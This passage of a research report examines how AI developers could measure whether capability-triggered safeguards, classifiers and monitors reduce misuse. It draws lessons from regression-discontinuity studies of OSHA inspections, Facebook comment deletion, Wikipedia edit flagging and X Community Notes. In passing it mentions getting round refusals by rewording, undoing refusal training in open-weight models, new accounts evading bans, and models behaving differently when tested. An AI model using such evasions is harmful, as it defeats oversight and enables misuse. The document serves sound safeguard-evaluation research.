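Regulators and online platforms also apply protective measures when a score passes a cutoff, far more often than AI developers do. The US workplace safety regulator has inspected worksites with high injury rates. Facebook deletes comments that a classifier rates as likely incitement, and Wikipedia flags edits that are probably damaging. Researchers have used RD to study the effects of these measures, and they also had a randomized trial of the inspection programme.

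### Workplace inspections

From 1999 to 2014, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran the Site-Specific Targeting programme. It used a yearly survey of 60,000 to 80,000 establishments to calculate each one's number of serious cases per 100 full-time workers. Serious cases are injuries and illnesses that lead to days off, restricted work or a job transfer. Establishments above a cutoff went on a primary list for inspection. For inspections between April 2004 and August 2005, the cutoff was 15 serious cases per 100 workers, or 10 counting only those with days off.

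Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used 154,808 pairs of survey records from 61,702 establishments, with the records in each pair taken four years apart. The running variable came from the first record. The outcome was the rate of serious cases in the first calendar year after the inspections, taken from the second record. The researchers used a fuzzy design because OSHA could not inspect every establishment on its list. The share of establishments inspected jumped by 22.7 percentage points at the cutoff. They estimated that an inspection prevented 1.607 serious cases per 100 workers, about 20 per cent of the rate near the cutoff.

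The estimate is significant at the 5 per cent level, so its 95 per cent interval lies within roughly −3.2 to 0. With controls for year, state, industry and union activity it becomes −1.792, and other bandwidths and curves give values from −1.101 to −2.650. The figures of 22.7 and 1.607 first appeared in a draft of February 2017 and are unchanged in the December revision. The abstract of the published version, Li and Singleton (2019), gives no figures but describes the same pattern, in which serious cases fell in the first year after the inspections, with no effect in later years or on other injury rates.

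The true effect may be somewhat smaller. Li and Singleton matched survey records to inspection records by name and address, and estimate that they found only 82.7 per cent of the inspections. Missed inspections make the jump in treatment look too small, which exaggerates the effect. Correcting for this could shrink the estimate to −1.329.

A bigger worry is that employers report their own injuries. The total case rate, which also includes injuries that need only medical treatment, fell by just 0.569, which was not significant. Li and Singleton suggest that inspections made injuries less severe, but inspected employers might instead have started recording them as less severe. Among establishments that OSHA inspected again within a year, it cited 0.32 per cent of those above the cutoff and 0.35 per cent of those below it for record-keeping violations. The similar rates offer some reassurance,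 though inspectors can only cite the misreporting they notice.

The results by industry are another reason to doubt the size of the effect. The estimates are −1.050 for manufacturing, 0.626 for health services and −0.124 for other industries, and none is significant. The estimate for all establishments should fall within the range of these three, but it is −1.792. Chance or different bandwidths could explain the gap.

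In their February draft, Li and Singleton also checked states outside the programme, where crossing the cutoff should have made no difference. The estimated change in the rate of serious cases there was −0.028, with a standard error of 0.250, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.46. In the programme, the estimated effect was −1.607 among compliers, who made up 22.7 per cent of establishments. That equals a fall of 0.36 across all establishments at the cutoff, so the check could have missed a false effect as large as the one they found in the programme.

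### A trial and an RD of the same programme

The U.S. Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, commissioned its own evaluation. Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, report on a randomized trial with 2,520 worksites. Half were in a test of warning letters and half in a test of a letter plus an inspection. In the second test, OSHA inspected 73.3 per cent of the worksites assigned to an inspection and 6.8 per cent of the controls.

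OSHA cancelled the survey that would have supplied the trial's later injury rates, so the evaluators had to rely on records from inspectors' follow-up visits. These gave an injury rate for only 572 of the 1,265 worksites in the inspection test. The share of worksites with missing data also differed between the treatment and control groups, which weakened the protection that randomization gives. Peto and colleagues reweighted the remaining worksites to compensate, but nobody can test whether this worked.

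They added an RD to address these problems. It covers 7,045 worksites near the programme's cutoffs, with injury rates from 2006, inspections from 2008 and outcomes from 2010 and 2011. A worksite could qualify for the list on either of two injury rates, so they subtracted each cutoff from its rate and used the larger difference. $R_i$ is constructed the same way for two capability evaluations.

The trial and the RD estimate different effects, so their results can't be compared directly. For worksites on the primary list, the trial's estimate of the effect of being assigned to an inspection on the rate of serious cases was −0.99, with an interval of −2.86 to 0.88. The RD estimate of −0.075 is the effect of receiving an inspection. To make the two comparable, we can divide the trial's estimate by the difference in inspection rates, 73.3 − 6.8 = 66.5 percentage points. This assumes that primary-list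 worksites had about the same inspection rates as the whole group and that the letters had no effect of their own.

| Design | Injury rates used for selection | Sample | Rise in share inspected (points) | Serious cases per 100 workers, effect of an inspection | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, primary list | 2009 | 275 worksites with outcomes | 66.5 | −1.49 | −4.30 to 1.32 |
| Department's RD, primary cutoff | 2006 | 1,425 worksites | 16.6 | −0.08 | −3.96 to 3.81 |
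| RD on eleven years of surveys | 1997–2007 | 154,808 pairs of records | 22.7 | −1.61 | −3.2 to 0 at the widest |

Peto and colleagues correctly see no contradiction between the results of their two designs, but the estimates are too imprecise to detect any but a large disagreement. They differ by 1.4 cases, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.4. The difference would have had to be about 4.8 cases to be statistically significant, which is large relative to the average rate of 7.0 among the trial's primary-list controls. The two designs also measure slightly different things, because the trial covers all worksites on the list and the RD covers only those near the cutoff.

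Li and Singleton's estimate lies inside both intervals. They also found a small and insignificant effect when they used only the 2007 survey, as the department's RD did. Either one year of data is too little or inspections were less effective that year. They cite a better benchmark, an earlier experiment by Levine, Toffel and Johnson on random inspections at 409 establishments in California. Those inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent, about half the 20 per cent that Li and Singleton found, though in different industries and a single state. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the RD result but not its size.

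OSHA also had a secondary list with a lower cutoff, and it inspected those worksites only if resources allowed. In the department's data, the share of worksites inspected was 0.7 percentage points lower just above that cutoff than just below it, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Worksites below the cutoff often got inspections under other programmes. The rate of serious cases was 0.31 per 100 workers higher above the cutoff. Dividing that by the small negative difference in inspections produced an estimate that inspection led to 46 fewer cases per 100 workers, at worksites that averaged about 4. The interval ran from −287 to 195, and Peto and colleagues rightly call the estimate unreliable.

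### Deleted comments on Facebook

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied a classifier that scores each Facebook comment from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that pass one cutoff, and it deletes those that pass a higher one and warns the user. The researchers searched 412 million comments made in the summer of 2022 for each user's first comment within 0.05 of a cutoff, then followed what the user did next.

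The design is fuzzy because users can report a comment that scores below the cutoff, and other systems can prevent the deletion of one that scores above it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues graph the jump in deletions but do not state its size or disclose the cutoffs.

Among 162,149 users with no recent violations, deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook later hid or deleted by 0.117 per user over the next seven days, with an interval of 0.084 to 0.151. Users just below the cutoff averaged 0.23, so rule-breaking fell by about half. But users also posted about 4.6 fewer comments, from an average of 13, so rule-breaking per comment fell by only about a quarter. The size of an effect on AI incidents also depends on whether it is measured as a count or a rate.

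Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the effect on rule-breaking lasts longer than the effect on posting, but their evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Their figures are totals since the deletion, and the reduction in rule-breaking was 0.196 after 21 days and 0.192 after 28, so there is no sign of a further benefit in the fourth week. The estimated loss of comments shrank to 2.0 after 28 days, but its interval runs from a loss of 10 to a gain of 6.

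They also measured spillovers by treating each discussion thread as one case. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment led to 0.95 fewer hidden or deleted comments later, compared with an average of 1.5 just below the cutoff. Most of this reduction came from other participants, since it was still 0.88 (interval 0.22 to 1.53) excluding the original commenter. An analysis that followed only the user who broke the rules would have missed the effect on other participants. In longer threads, the estimate was an increase of 2.3 (interval −3.0 to 7.6).

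Hiding a comment had almost no effect on its author's later rule-breaking. The estimated effect for 723,278 users with no recent violations was 0.007, with an interval of −0.011 to 0.026. The interval rules out a reduction larger than about a tenth of the one from deletion, so this null result is much more informative than those for workplace inspections.

The main weakness is the comparison group. Facebook had already hidden most comments just below the deletion cutoff, so the estimates measure what deletion adds to hiding. A jump at OpenAI's Critical threshold would have the same limitation. The outcome also includes only the violations that Facebook caught, so a user who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have stopped making them.

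### Flagged edits on Wikipedia

Wikipedia monitors edits with a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that each edit is damaging. If the probability passes one of three cutoffs, the software flags the edit for volunteer moderators as "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) compared edits within 0.03 of each cutoff on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. The score fully determines the flag, so the design is sharp. The study measured whether another user reverted, or undid, the edit within 48 hours.

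The table gives their 95 per cent intervals for the English edition.

| Flag | Edits near the cutoff, all editions | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 14.2 million | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 2.3 million | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 0.4 million | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |

Edits just above a cutoff are hardly more damaging than edits just below it, so the threefold rise in reverts at the lowest cutoff comes from moderators catching more of the damage. A researcher who used reverts to measure bad editing would wrongly conclude that flags make editors behave worse. Counting AI incidents has the same problem when monitoring improves at the cutoff.

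The extra reverts do not seem to have been mistakes. TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured the share of moderators' reverts that a third user then undid. For editors without an account, this share fell slightly at the "likely damaging" cutoff, from 3.08 to 2.81 per cent. For registered editors without a profile page, they detected no change.

The study's main limitation for judging safeguards is that it measures what moderators did but not how the flagged editors behaved afterwards. Two of the cutoffs also have problems, including the highest. Bots on some language editions automatically revert edits that pass it, so a second treatment starts at the same score as the flag.

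At the lowest cutoff, the reversion rate rises by about 10 percentage points for registered editors and 6 for unregistered ones, but by more than 11 for all editors together. If the mix of editors were the same on both sides of the cutoff, the combined rise would be between 6 and 10. Either the mix changes at the cutoff or the fitted curves are somewhat wrong, but neither seems likely to fully explain a threefold rise.

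### Published notes on X

Community Notes lets users of X write corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and an algorithm turns the ratings into a helpfulness score that gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. A note becomes eligible for publication when its score passes 0.4. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) asked whether publishing an author's first note makes them more likely to write another, in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*. Publication rewards the author instead of restraining them, so this study is the least similar to AI safeguards of those compared here.

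In a revised version with data up to June 2026, they estimate that publication raises the probability of a second note by 9.6 percentage points, from a baseline of about 69 per cent. The estimate uses 9,999 notes near the cutoff, and its interval runs from −3.3 to 23.5 points, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

The main problem is that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues used each note's final score as the running variable. Scores keep changing as ratings come in, so the final score is often not the one that led to publication. More than 90 per cent of notes with final scores between 0.40 and 0.42 had been published at some point, but so had a substantial minority of those between 0.35 and 0.38. X publishes its ratings and code, so anyone can in principle recalculate a note's score at any moment, but doing this for every moment would have taken far more computing power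 than the team had.

They used a fuzzy design to handle these exceptions, but it may not be enough. RD needs a score that the treatment cannot affect, and if publication attracts new raters, it changes the final score and so helps determine which side of the cutoff a note ends up on.

X also lets a published note's score fall to 0.39 before withdrawing the note, so 77.9 per cent of notes with final scores between 0.39 and 0.40 had been published despite being below the cutoff. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues excluded all notes within 0.01 of the cutoff, as in a donut-hole analysis.

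A further check at false cutoffs of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45 found no significant effects. The check at 0.35 is flawed, however, because its window extends 0.081 in each direction and so includes the real cutoff at 0.40.

### What capability thresholds lack

All of these studies had much larger samples than a study of AI models could. Even with 1,425 worksites near the primary cutoff, the department's RD estimate was uncertain by about four serious cases per 100 workers in either direction, while the average was below five. The precise results for Facebook required data on more than 100,000 users. AI developers have samples this large only for accounts and requests.

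Most of these systems also used a recorded score and a fixed rule. Wikipedia's cutoffs changed over time and differed between languages, which could have ruined the comparison. But its software logged each edit's score when the edit was made, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues used configuration records and server logs to work out which cutoff had applied. Nobody could do this for OpenAI's decision on Astra, because there was no numerical cutoff to recover. For developers who do adopt one, the study of X suggests that publishing the data and code is not enough if researchers can't easily find the score on which the decision was based.

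Employers in the inspection studies reported their injury rates before OSHA set that year's cutoffs, so they could not manipulate their rates to fall just below the line. Li and Singleton found no sign of bunching just below the cutoffs. In some years OSHA left the cutoffs unchanged, which made them easier to predict. When Li and Singleton kept only each establishment's first pair of records, from years with a new cutoff, the estimated effect was still negative but no longer significant (13,101 pairs).

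An AI developer should not copy OSHA in setting the cutoff after the scores are in. OSHA did not produce the scores and had little reason to favour one factory over another, but a developer scores its own models and could move the cutoff to suit them. An outside body could set the cutoff after the developer submitted its scores, but it would have to follow a rule fixed in advance, or it could pick out particular models too.

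The inspection and Facebook studies also measured outcomes the same way on both sides of the cutoff. OSHA sent the same survey to establishments whether or not it had inspected them, and Facebook's classifier scored later comments from both groups of users. The trial had a stronger design in principle, but it lost this advantage when OSHA cancelled the survey. A developer that turns on better monitoring at the cutoff also loses it, because outcomes are then measured differently on each side.

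## How many models are needed and which designs would do better

With 24 models, the RD estimate has a standard error of 5.34 percentage points, so a study of that size could easily miss a large effect. More models would make the estimate more precise, but developers release too few. With other designs, researchers could learn more from existing models, or from user accounts and requests.

### The sample size in the example

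A study's power is its probability of finding a statistically significant effect when a real effect of a given size exists. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) sets out the usual calculation, in which the researcher fixes the risk of a false positive and the desired power, then solves for the smallest sample that meets both. With a 5 per cent risk and 80 per cent power, the true effect must be at least 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

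With $m$ models at each of the six scores, the standard error is $10.68/\sqrt{m}$ points. Detecting an effect of $\tau$ points therefore takes

$$m = \left(\frac{2.80 \times 10.68}{\tau}\right)^2$$

models at each score. For a reduction of 10 points, that is 9 models at each score, or 54 in all. For 5 points it is 36 at each score, or 216 in all.

These figures don't account for bias. The table adds the numbers for an honest interval with $K = 2$ and the same window, and for an experiment that applies the safeguards to a randomly chosen half of the models at each score. The true curves are straight in every column.

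| Reduction in misuse (points) | Models for RD, ignoring bias | Models for RD with an honest interval, $K = 2$ | Models for a randomized experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 | 108 | 12 |
| 5 | 216 | 2,382 | 46 |

A narrower window would lower the number of models needed from 2,382 to about 900. But no number of models would be enough to detect a reduction of less than 2 points, because with $K = 2$ the curve could bend that much between 13 and 14 tasks.

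The experiment needs far fewer models because it compares models with the same score, without extrapolating. Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021) warn in *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* that an RD study often needs a sample orders of magnitude larger than that of an equally accurate experiment. In practice, the gap can be larger than in the table because researchers discard cases far from the cutoff.

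Small studies also tend to overstate the effects they find. If the safeguards really lowered misuse by 5 points, a study of 24 models would find a significant effect only about 15 per cent of the time. To be significant, its estimate would have to be at least 10.5 points, more than twice the true effect. Stommes and colleagues collected 45 RD studies from three leading political science journals and found about three times as many main results just above the threshold for significance as just below it. Most of the studies they could reanalyse had too little power to detect anything but large effects. Many of these studies used close elections, which are scarce but still far more numerous than frontier models.

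### Counting incidents instead

If the outcome is a count of rare, independent incidents, precision depends on how many incidents occur. Let $N_0$ and $N_1$ be the expected counts without and with safeguards, for equal amounts of use. The logarithm of the ratio of the two counts has a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/N_0 + 1/N_1}$. Halving the count changes that logarithm by 0.693. For this change to equal 2.80 standard errors, the expected counts must be about 49 incidents without safeguards and 24 with them.

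That calculation treats the two groups as equally capable. If the researcher also has to fit a slope on each side of the cutoff, as in the 24-model example, the study needs about 65 expected incidents at each lower score and 33 at each upper score, which raises the total from 73 to 294. Incidents may also come in campaigns. If each campaign causes five incidents, the 49 incidents must instead be 49 campaigns, or about 245 incidents.

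A popular product might supply that many, but heavy use doesn't make up for a shortage of models. Suppose the true incident rates of models with the same score differ by about 30 per cent. With 24 models, the power to detect a halving of the incident rate would level off at about 74 per cent, even with unlimited use.

### How many frontier models there are

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives one of the longest public series of scores on comparable tests. METR added 20 named models between March 2025 and May 2026, or about 17 a year, plus some from the Qwen family. If models gained one task every two months, the frontier would pass through the scores from 11 to 16 in a year. Even if every model added that year scored in that range and every developer used the same cutoff, a researcher would have only about 17 models, and detecting a 10-point effect takes 54.

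Real models are much more spread out. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, scored about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview nine months later, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR's series also had no results in May 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, partly because each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

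Other counts are of similar size. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute evaluated more than 30 models in its first two years. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, projected that about 30 notable models would have used more than $10^{26}$ operations in training by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. The models in such counts may not all have taken the same tests. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, based the Chinese model Kimi K3's overall cyber score on one benchmark of 41 tasks, while the other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas.

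### Models that are related to each other

The calculation of 54 models assumes that each adds independent information, but many models are variants of others. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further, so Epoch AI counts the two as one. Models in a family often have the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one probably works on the others.

Suppose the nine models at each score came from three families of three, and the misuse rates of siblings had a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$. For families of size $n$ with equal scores, the variance of each average is larger by a factor of

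$$1 + (n - 1)\rho = 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2.$$

The study would then need 18 models at each score, or 108 in all. Sibling models on opposite sides of the cutoff are more useful, because subtracting one's outcome from the other's removes the effects of whatever they have in common.

### Capability, time and safeguards rising together

Newer models are usually more capable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the institute's first two years of testing, found performance in some areas doubling every eight months. A capability cutoff therefore roughly matches a date, with unprotected models released before it and protected ones after it.

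A steady trend over time does not bias the RD estimate. If attackers' methods improve gradually, the improvement becomes part of the slope, and the lower line still predicts 29 per cent at 14 tasks. But a sudden change can bias it. Suppose a new kind of jailbreak becomes public after developers have tested the models that solve 13 tasks but before they test those that solve 14, and it raises misuse of all the later models by 6 points. The estimated effect would then be −5 points instead of −11. Developers could avoid this by running the same attacks on old and new models on the same day, although changes in training between releases could still bias the estimate.

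Safeguards also improve over time. In the example, misuse rises by 3 points per task below the cutoff but only 2 above it. If developers strengthened their safeguards with each model, that alone could explain the gentler slope, and the upper line would not show how any one version of the safeguards performs on more capable models.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken the link between capability and safeguards. Their developers can't monitor every copy or ban people from using it, and users can often undo refusal training. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months.

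If such a model served as the missing unprotected case, a difference in real incidents would partly reflect attackers' choice of model. They may choose it because it lacks safeguards or because it's cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. Testing both models on a fixed set of attacks would remove that problem, but the results would still reflect differences in how the two companies trained their models.

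### Pooling developers with different cutoffs

A researcher could gather more models by combining developers and measuring each model's distance from its own developer's cutoff, as with a cutoff that moves over time. Different cutoffs also produce protected and unprotected models with the same score, which a single cutoff cannot do. Suppose developer A starts applying safeguards at 13 tasks and developer B at 15. At 12 tasks, neither developer's models have safeguards, and misuse averages 21 per cent for A's models and 25 per cent for B's. At 14 tasks, only A's models have safeguards, and the averages are 16 and 31 per cent. The gap grows from 4 points to 15, so the estimated effect of safeguards is −11 points. This assumes that without safeguards A's models would still have been 4 points better at 14 tasks. Cattaneo and Titiunik describe methods that use this kind of assumption to estimate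 effects away from a cutoff.

The assumption would fail if developer A's greater caution also led it to take more care over its most capable models in other ways. Few developers have capability thresholds, and their safeguards differ, so an average effect pooled across developers may not describe the effect of any real set of safeguards.

Pooling also needs a common scale. Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a general capability index and a separate one for cyber. The general index covers only models with at least four benchmark results, and a model's past score can change when results for other models are added. No developer is known to use either index as its safeguard trigger, so there's no reason to expect a jump in safeguards at any particular value. The indices could help check whether two developers' models are equally capable, but the running variable would still have to be each developer's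 own score.

### RD on accounts and requests

There are enough accounts for regression discontinuity, and Astra already refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. OpenAI hasn't published how it assesses accounts, so suppose that each one has a risk score from 0 to 1 and that the stricter refusals start at 0.8.

If 2 per cent of accounts near the cutoff obtained prohibited help within a month under the normal boundary, and 1 per cent did under the stricter one, a randomized experiment would need about 4,600 accounts to detect the difference with 80 per cent power. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) shows that RD needs four times as many cases as an experiment if scores are spread evenly around the cutoff and the outcome changes linearly with the score. Under those conditions, RD would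 need about 18,500 accounts. The Facebook study of deleted comments had nearly nine times as many users.

The researcher should use the risk score that first triggered the stricter boundary, because the extra refusals might raise later scores. OpenAI also monitors high-risk accounts with more context, so the researcher has to run the same detector on both groups afterwards to avoid counting better detection as more misuse.

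RD could also work on single requests if a classifier blocks those above a certain score. The researcher has to measure what the user obtains afterwards, because the blocked request itself can't succeed. If 30 per cent of requests just below the cutoff yield harmful help, and 20 per cent of blocked users get the same help by rewording, the block lowers success by 10 percentage points, not 30. One determined user may send hundreds of requests, so the sample size depends on the number of users.

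A similar design could apply to monitoring that stops tasks. If the monitoring system intervenes when a task's score passes a cutoff, comparing tasks just above and just below the cutoff could help estimate the effect of intervening. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, so there are no unmonitored tasks of that kind for comparison. The intervention also differs between products. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, while through the API the task stops.

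None of these designs estimates the effect of the model-level trigger. Let $Y_j(m, s)$ be the outcome for account $j$, where $m = 1$ if the model has the safeguards that the capability threshold requires and $s = 1$ if the account is under the stricter boundary. Let $Q_j$ be its risk score and $S_j$ the boundary that this score gives it. Account-level RD estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_j(1,1) - Y_j(1,0) \mid Q_j = 0.8],$$

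whereas the effect of the model-level trigger is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_j(1,S_j) - Y_j(0,0)].$$

The model's general safeguards apply on both sides of the account cutoff, so comparing the two sides doesn't measure their effect. The next table uses invented monthly incidents for 100,000 accounts to show how large that unmeasured effect can be.

| Accounts | No triggered safeguards | General safeguards only | General safeguards and stricter boundary |
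|---|---|---|---|
| 99,000 ordinary | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 high-risk | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 140 | 60 | 50 |

The trigger prevents 90 incidents, 10 of them through the stricter boundary. If the boundary worked equally well on every high-risk account, RD would find a reduction of 1 percentage point among them. That would help OpenAI decide where to put the account cutoff, but it would not cover the other 80 prevented incidents. The estimate could also be too favourable, since a blocked attacker can open a new account with a lower risk score.

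### Running one model with and without its safeguards

A developer can measure the effect of safeguards on a particular model by attacking it with the safeguards on and again with them off, which keeps capability the same in both conditions. Suppose 29 per cent of 1,000 independent attempts succeed with the safeguards off and 18 per cent of another 1,000 succeed with them on. The estimated effect is −11 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −14.7 to −7.3. This estimate from one model is much more precise than the RD estimate from 24 models, but it would be far less precise if each set of 1,000 attempts consisted of lightly reworded copies of 20 attacks.

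Testers already run models with safeguards off, but this design also requires repeating the same attacks with safeguards on. For its comparison with Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI had the system-level safeguards of American closed models disabled to measure the models' maximum capabilities. OpenAI ran its honeypot test with safeguards in observation-only mode, where they can monitor the model without intervening. It also concluded from retrospective tests that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Such tests can show whether a safeguard would have caught the original action, but not what the model would have tried next.

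On-off tests can also measure the effect of each safeguard in a bundle. Suppose misuse succeeds in 29 per cent of attempts with no safeguards, 20 per cent with a classifier alone, 22 per cent with monitoring alone and 18 per cent with both. The classifier cuts the success rate by 9 points by itself but by only 4 when monitoring is already on, because the two catch many of the same attacks. A developer deciding whether to drop the classifier and keep monitoring would need the second figure. Three safeguards give eight combinations to test and five give 32, but each run helps to measure every safeguard that the test varies.

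Some safeguards, such as refusal training, can't be switched off for a test because they change the model's weights. The closest comparison is a version saved before that training, or a second version trained without it. Switching safeguards on and off also can't measure the effect of restricted access or the threat of a ban, because these change who tries to misuse the model. The tests provide little evidence about attackers who adapt over months, or about a model that behaves differently when its inputs resemble a test. They measure what the safeguards can do when they're on, not whether the developer would have switched them on anyway without a threshold.

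### Randomizing near the cutoff

A tie-breaker design combines RD with an experiment. Cases that score above a band get the treatment, cases below it do not, and cases inside it are assigned at random. Owen and Varian cite a study of college aid in Nebraska that gave aid to the top students, gave none to the bottom students, and used a lottery to choose who received it in the middle group.

Let $\Delta$ be the share of cases inside the band. If scores are evenly spread, half the cases get the treatment, and a straight line fits each group, Owen and Varian find that the precision relative to RD is

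$$1 + 3\Delta^2(2 - \Delta^2).$$

The last column below shows the benefit lost by randomizing, because the treatment no longer goes only to the cases with the highest scores. This loss grows with $\Delta^2$ if those cases benefit most.

| Share randomized | Precision relative to RD | Cases needed to match an RD with 1,000 | Cost as a share of a full experiment's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0% |
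| One third | 1.63 | 614 | 11% |
| One half | 2.31 | 432 | 25% |
| Two thirds | 3.07 | 325 | 44% |
| All | 4 | 250 | 100% |

The advantage over RD is much larger if the curves are quadratic, because the band contains both treated and untreated cases, which reduces the need to extrapolate.

Owen and Varian had customer loyalty plans and scholarships in mind, where leaving someone out means a lost sale or a missed opportunity. Average loss is the wrong measure for safeguards against biological weapons, because one disaster could outweigh everything learned from the experiment. A developer that has concluded that a model needs such safeguards shouldn't decide at random whether to release it without them, and OpenAI's framework would forbid doing so.

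The developer can instead randomize below the threshold, by adding safeguards that its policy doesn't require. In the 24-model example, it could protect two randomly chosen models of the four at 12 tasks and two of the four at 13, and still protect every model at 14 or above. If the straight lines are right, comparing protected and unprotected models with the same score would give an average effect of −9.5 points, with a standard error of 4.24 and an interval of −17.8 to −1.2. This interval excludes zero without assuming any limit on curvature, and it uses only eight models.

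Eight models is still very few. There are only 36 ways to draw the lots, so an exact permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/36, or about 0.06. Randomizing at 11 tasks as well would lower that minimum to 2/216, or about 0.01. The estimate also applies only to models slightly below the threshold, while the developer would want to know about those above it. If the safeguards on models above the threshold are already adequate, the developer could randomize an additional one.

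OpenAI could do the same with accounts by applying the stricter boundary to a random half of those with risk scores between 0.7 and 0.8, and to all those above 0.8. Some legitimate users would then get extra refusals.

### Switching safeguards on in stages

A developer that introduces a safeguard for everyone on the same day can compare incidents before and after, but the difference will also include the effects of anything else that changed that week. Some researchers call this RD with time as the running variable, though Cattaneo and Titiunik consider it generally hard to reconcile with a traditional RD design.

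Introducing a safeguard in stages lets a developer measure its effect without keeping it from any account for long. Suppose the developer switches on a new classifier for another random fifth of accounts each week, so that all accounts have it from the fifth week. In each of the first four weeks, accounts with and without the classifier face the same news and new jailbreaks. Comparing them week by week is about 80 per cent as informative as keeping half the accounts without the classifier for all four weeks. The comparison estimates the short-run effect of that classifier on that model. The estimate will be too large if attackers move to accounts that don't have the classifier yet, and it can't include effects that take longer than a month to appear.

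Even a four-week delay would be too long for a safeguard that a model needs before release. Staging is better suited to upgrading safeguards that are already sufficient or loosening strict ones. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and it planned to extend access for advanced cybersecurity work from the first testers to more defenders. If OpenAI used a lottery to decide which approved organisations got access first, those still waiting would serve as a comparison group. Few approved organisations are likely to be attackers, so the comparison would measure the benefits of access and accidental harm better than deliberate misuse.

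### Records a developer would have to keep

All these designs depend on records that only the developer can make during testing. For every test run, including those that staff discard, the developer should record the date, the unrounded score, the prompts and tools, and the exact versions of the model and the test. A model's name is not enough, because versions with the same name can score differently. AISI, for example, got stronger cyber results from a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview than from the version it had tested first.

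Scores can also change later. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. If a developer had acted on the uncorrected scores, those would be the running variable, so developers should keep both the original and corrected scores. AISI scores models on a fixed 70 of its 96 short cyber tasks so that it can compare them over time, and developers could also keep a fixed set of tasks when they replace a test.

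The developer should record each cutoff and the date it took effect, and give a copy to an outside body before testing starts. It should also record who made each decision, which scores they had seen and why they made any exception. Stommes and colleagues recommend that researchers register their analysis in advance where possible, which requires knowing the rule before seeing the outcomes.

The record of safeguards needs to include the version of every classifier, refusal boundary and monitor, and the dates each was active for each model and group of accounts. The developer also needs to count use by model version, product and level of access so that researchers can calculate incident rates. For account-level designs, it has to save each account's risk score at the moment stricter treatment began, and the scores of accounts that narrowly avoided it.
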